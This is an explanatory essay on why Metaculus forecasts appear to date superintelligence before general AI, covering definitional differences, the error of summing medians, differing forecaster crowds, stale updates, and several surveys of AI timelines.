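Metaculus defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as the best humans in each field. Its examples include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and science worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may do these things itself or design other agents to do them, such as one robot that plays football and another that operates on brains. Any skill it could acquire in less than seven days also counts.

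General AI has to be "a single unified software system" that passes four tests. One is an adversarial Turing test, in which judges question a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves part of the wording from March 2026, and the LessWrong post quotes an earlier version of all four tests.

| What general AI requires | Does superintelligence require it too? |
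|---|---|
| Passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio | Yes, if passing for human counts as a task |
| Assembling a model Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot | Yes, because physical tasks count |
| Averaging at least 90 percent on questions from many fields | Yes, if the best specialists would score that much |
| Solving 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each | Yes, if the best programmers could |
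| Being one unified system | No, because it may design separate agents |
| Having been tested and publicly announced | No, because it only has to be created |

The superintelligence definition therefore covers the four tests, including the robot, but it does not strictly entail general AI. A superintelligence might consist of hundreds of separate specialist systems. However, it would be as good as the best human software designers, so it would probably need much less than ten months to build one system that passes the four tests.

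Public announcement leaves more room for a delay. If a company built a superintelligence in January 2030 and kept it secret until November, the dates would match those on Metaculus. Probably few forecasters had this in mind, and Metaculus would also find it hard to date a secret superintelligence.

Secrecy aside, one would expect general AI to come well before superintelligence, because the tests for general AI are much easier. Many hobbyists can assemble a model car, but very few people can win a Nobel Prize, and hardly any Nobel laureates could also play professional football.

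Forecasters may not have read the definitions this closely. Someone might take "superintelligent" to mean a brilliant program in a data centre, then see that the general AI question requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari. They could sensibly expect the program first. Their dates would be coherent for the milestones they had in mind, though not for the ones Metaculus defined.

### Adding two medians

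The January 2030 date comes from adding the median wait to the median date for weak AGI, so it need not be a date that anyone on Metaculus forecast. The sum of two medians is generally not the median of the sum. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed this out and noted that the problem would remain even if the same people had answered every question and each had answered consistently.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that weak AGI is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years. However long it takes, superintelligence is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 10 years after that. Each median is 2 years, so adding them gives 4. But there are nine equally likely totals:

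2, 3, 3, 4, **11**, 11, 12, 12, 20

The forecaster's median for superintelligence is the middle value, 11 years, but adding the medians gives 4. If the forecaster's median for general AI is 8 years, the sum puts superintelligence four years before general AI, when its median is three years later.

The total is so much later because there are two stages, and a long delay at either one makes the whole process long. The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same way. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that the wait between weak AGI and superintelligence would be shorter than 8.45 months, and a 25% chance that it would be longer than 117 months, or nearly ten years.

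How far the medians are from adding up also depends on whether a late weak AGI makes the wait afterwards longer. If the two are perfectly linked, with later dates for weak AGI always going with longer waits, the medians add exactly and superintelligence stays at January 2030. If the two are independent, the median for superintelligence is around the start of 2032, more than a year after general AI. This is a rough estimate that treats the crowd as one forecaster and fits smooth curves to the published quartiles. The same method gives these probabilities:

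| By | General AI | Superintelligence, if independent | Superintelligence, if perfectly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2028 | 25% | about 20% | about 35% |
| 8 November 2030 | 50% | about 43% | about 54% |
| October 2036 | 75% | about 67% | about 71% |

If superintelligence entailed general AI, general AI would be at least as probable as superintelligence by any date. The forecasts are consistent with this at all three dates if the stages are independent, but inconsistent with it at the first two if the stages are perfectly linked.

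The time until weak AGI and the time from weak AGI to superintelligence are probably partly correlated. A chip shortage, for example, could delay weak AGI and everything after it, but the last steps to superintelligence could also be hard for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Adding medians could therefore explain all or only part of the ten-month gap. It could even explain the three-year gap of October 2025, when treating the two times as independent would have put superintelligence in about mid-2033, the same time as general AI.

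### Different crowds and different starting points

By the second half of 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, but only 357 had forecast how long the wait for superintelligence would be. Even if all 357 had answered both questions, they would be less than a fifth of the people who forecast general AI. They might also be unrepresentative, since people who expect superintelligence soon are probably more interested in a question about it.

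For example, 80 out of 100 forecasters might expect weak AGI in 2028, general AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2040, while the other 20 expect them in 2027, 2028 and 2029. All 100 forecast the dates of weak AGI and general AI, but only those 20 forecast the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence. The medians are then 2028 for weak AGI, 2035 for general AI and two years for the wait. Adding the wait to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in 2030, five years before general AI, even though all 100 forecasters expect it after general AI.

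The choice of crowd can change a forecast by years. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the general AI question with the same criteria, and its expected year was 2036. Part of the difference from Metaculus arises because an expected year is an average, and a small chance of a very late date affects an average more than a median.

Forecasters may also disagree about when the wait begins. Weak AGI has to pass a shorter, easier kind of Turing test and score 90 percent on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told* argued that a system that clearly isn't a general intelligence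 could meet all of these conditions.

A forecaster who ignores the conditions and takes "AGI" at face value might expect AGI in 2030 and superintelligence two years later, in 2032. If other forecasters follow the conditions and predict weak AGI in 2027, adding the first forecaster's two-year gap gives 2029 for superintelligence. That is three years earlier than the first forecaster expects, because the 2027 date and the two-year gap refer to different kinds of AI.

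The same discussion was about an offer to bet $10,000 on whether superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by the end of 2028. The commenter warned that the question might never have a clear answer, because even if everyone agreed that superintelligence had arrived, they would also have to agree on when weak AGI had arrived to measure the time between the two.

Forecasts can also conflict because, as another commenter on the LessWrong post mentioned, it is easy to forget to update them. Suppose a forecaster expects weak AGI in 2030, general AI in 2031 and superintelligence in 2032. On a separate question about the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence, she answers two years. Chatbots then improve faster than robots, so she moves weak AGI to 2027 and leaves general AI at 2031. If she forgets to update her two-year answer, it now implies superintelligence in 2029, two years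 before general AI.

Such neglect is plausible because few new people answer the question about the wait. Of its 357 forecasters, 283 had joined by November 2024. But the median fell from 42 months to 28, so some of them must have revised their answers or newcomers must have given much shorter ones. Neglect could also make the forecast date for superintelligence too late, for example if the date for weak AGI slipped from 2027 to 2030 and the forecaster left the wait unchanged.

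The range of possible answers can't explain the inversion. According to Metaculus, the scale starts at 0.033 months, or about one day. Forecasters who think superintelligence might come before weak AGI cannot record by how much. They can only put that probability in the category below one day, which held 1.2 percent of the total probability when the question had 320 forecasters. If they leave it out, their forecasts for superintelligence become later, not earlier.

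Under these definitions, superintelligence could arrive before weak AGI. To qualify as weak AGI, a system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A superintelligence trained on hundreds of them would fail this condition however good it was at maths. It could presumably train a second system on the permitted number within days, but perhaps nobody would ask it to do so.

Some of the forecasters may be inconsistent. Metaculus users don't trade with each other, so nobody can make money from a mismatch the way the bettor did from Carla, and the Sentience Institute questioned what incentive Metaculus users have to be accurate. But the published medians don't show that even one person dated superintelligence before human-level AI. Adding medians is the best single explanation, since it could produce the whole gap even if every forecaster were consistent.

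### Surveys that ask for separate dates

A survey can avoid adding medians by asking the same people to date each milestone, which the Metaculus questions and Müller and Bostrom's poll did not do for superintelligence. If nobody in such a survey dates superintelligence before human-level AI, the median date for superintelligence can't be earlier than the median for human-level AI. For instance, everyone who expects superintelligence by 2040 also expects human-level AI by 2040, so at least as many people expect human-level AI by then. If the median for superintelligence were earlier, at least one person would have to have dated superintelligence first, provided both medians included everyone's answers.

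*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. Participants estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond human level to superhuman intelligence. For each milestone, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), they gave a best estimate and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent confident that AI would reach it.

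*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that experts disagreed strongly about when AI would reach various milestones and in what order, though all of them put superhuman AI last or level with other milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another made a similar point about having to fake human irrationality and emotions. A third thought that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child.

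This is better evidence that experts expect superintelligence to come last than the Metaculus dates are. Participants could put the milestones in any order, and they reordered the other three, so they weren't just following the questionnaire's order. But 21 people is a very small sample, and AI Impacts suspects that the conference attracted optimists about human-level AI. The description of the last milestone, "going beyond the human level", also suggests that human level comes first.

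The other milestones also weren't human-level AI in the sense of matching people at every task. The Turing test comes closest, but AI Impacts notes that participants could interpret it in several ways. Some asked what it meant, and the interviewers encouraged them to imagine a one-hour version instead of a five-minute one.

The argument about hiding mental superiority could even support the view that superhuman AI will come before AI that passes a Turing test. If imitating a person is harder than doing great science, it might also be harder than becoming superhuman, since a superhuman machine would have even more to hide. Goertzel and colleagues see no good reason to spend money on teaching a machine to seem less intelligent than it is. Without that training, a superhuman AI could fail a Turing test for years. The experts may have thought that such a machine could easily imitate a person,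 or they may not have considered that it might fail.

For *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Participants guessed how many years it would take to create the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. They could also answer that it had already happened or never would. The median guesses were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

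The survey deliberately left these terms undefined, so nobody can check whether one milestone entails another. People apparently took AGI to be something less than human-level AI, perhaps a chatbot that can discuss anything. Anyone who uses AGI to mean human-level AI would conclude that the public expects superintelligence three years after human-level AI, but the survey's forecasts for the two are the same. Some of that agreement may come from rounding, because five years is a natural guess for someone with no particular date in mind.

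The medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", and these can be different people for each milestone. Suppose Fay expects human-level AI in 3 years and superintelligence in 4. Gus and Hana expect human-level AI in 10 and 20 years, but think superintelligence will never come. The median for human-level AI is 10 years. Without the two "never" answers, the median for superintelligence is Fay's 4 years, six years earlier than the median for human-level AI, even though each person's forecasts are consistent. If "never" counted as later than any date, the median for superintelligence would be "never".

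Equal medians can also hide a large number of inverted answers. Here are five invented people:

| | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 3 | Superintelligence |
| Person 2 | 5 | 4 | Superintelligence |
| Person 3 | 6 | 5 | Superintelligence |
| Person 4 | 7 | 6 | Superintelligence |
| Person 5 | 3 | 7 | Human-level AI |
| **Median** | 5 | 5 | |

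Four of the five expect superintelligence first, yet both medians are 5 years, as in the American survey. The medians could also both be 5 years if each person gave the same number for both milestones, in which case nobody's dates would be inverted. The survey's medians are therefore compatible with almost any share of Americans having inverted dates. Anthis and colleagues have made their data and code available, so researchers can count these people by comparing each person's two answers.

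### How to check an inverted forecast

With an individual's dates in hand, one can ask what the superintelligence will still lack when it arrives. Someone with a coherent inversion should be able to name a condition that human-level AI has to meet and superintelligence doesn't. The same answer can be a good reason for one pair of definitions and a mistake for another:

| What superintelligence will still lack | Does this justify the inversion on Metaculus? | Does it for Bostrom's 2014 superintelligence and HLMI? |
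|---|---|---|
| Skilful robots | No, superintelligence includes physical tasks | Yes, if manual work isn't cognitive performance |
| Skill in one kind of mental work | No, superintelligence includes any human task | Yes, "virtually all" allows exceptions |
| A price below human wages | No, passing the four tests doesn't require it | Yes, HLMI has to be cheaper than workers |
| Publicly announced test results | Yes, only general AI needs them | No, HLMI depends on what machines can do |

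If the forecaster can't name anything, the next step is to show them their two dates side by side. If they immediately change one, they probably hadn't compared their answers before. If they keep both, they may be using a different definition from the written one, and asking them for a machine that meets one definition but not the other should reveal it. For example, a forecaster who describes a genius program without a body is not thinking of superintelligence as Metaculus defines it.

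A good reason for giving superintelligence the higher probability must also be likely enough to account for the gap between the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance by 2030 and an announced general AI a 35 percent chance, because a company might keep its superintelligence secret. The chance of superintelligence without an announced general AI must then be at least 15 percent. The forecaster must therefore think that, if superintelligence arrives by 2030, there is at least a 30 percent chance that nobody will have announced a general AI by the end of that year. If the forecaster gives such secrecy only a 5 percent chance, the forecasts are incoherent even though the reason is sound.

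For a crowd, the calculation has to start with people who answered every question, so Metaculus could compare the forecasts of those among the 357 who also forecast weak AGI and general AI. That would remove the effect of different crowds, but not the problem of adding medians, because a person's forecasts for weak AGI and for the wait don't show how closely that person thinks the two are linked. Metaculus could avoid this problem by asking directly, "How likely is it that superintelligence will exist before anyone announces a general AI?" Two people could both give median dates of 2031 for general AI and 2032 for superintelligence, yet one might be certain of that order while the other thinks there is a 40 percent chance that superintelligence will come first.
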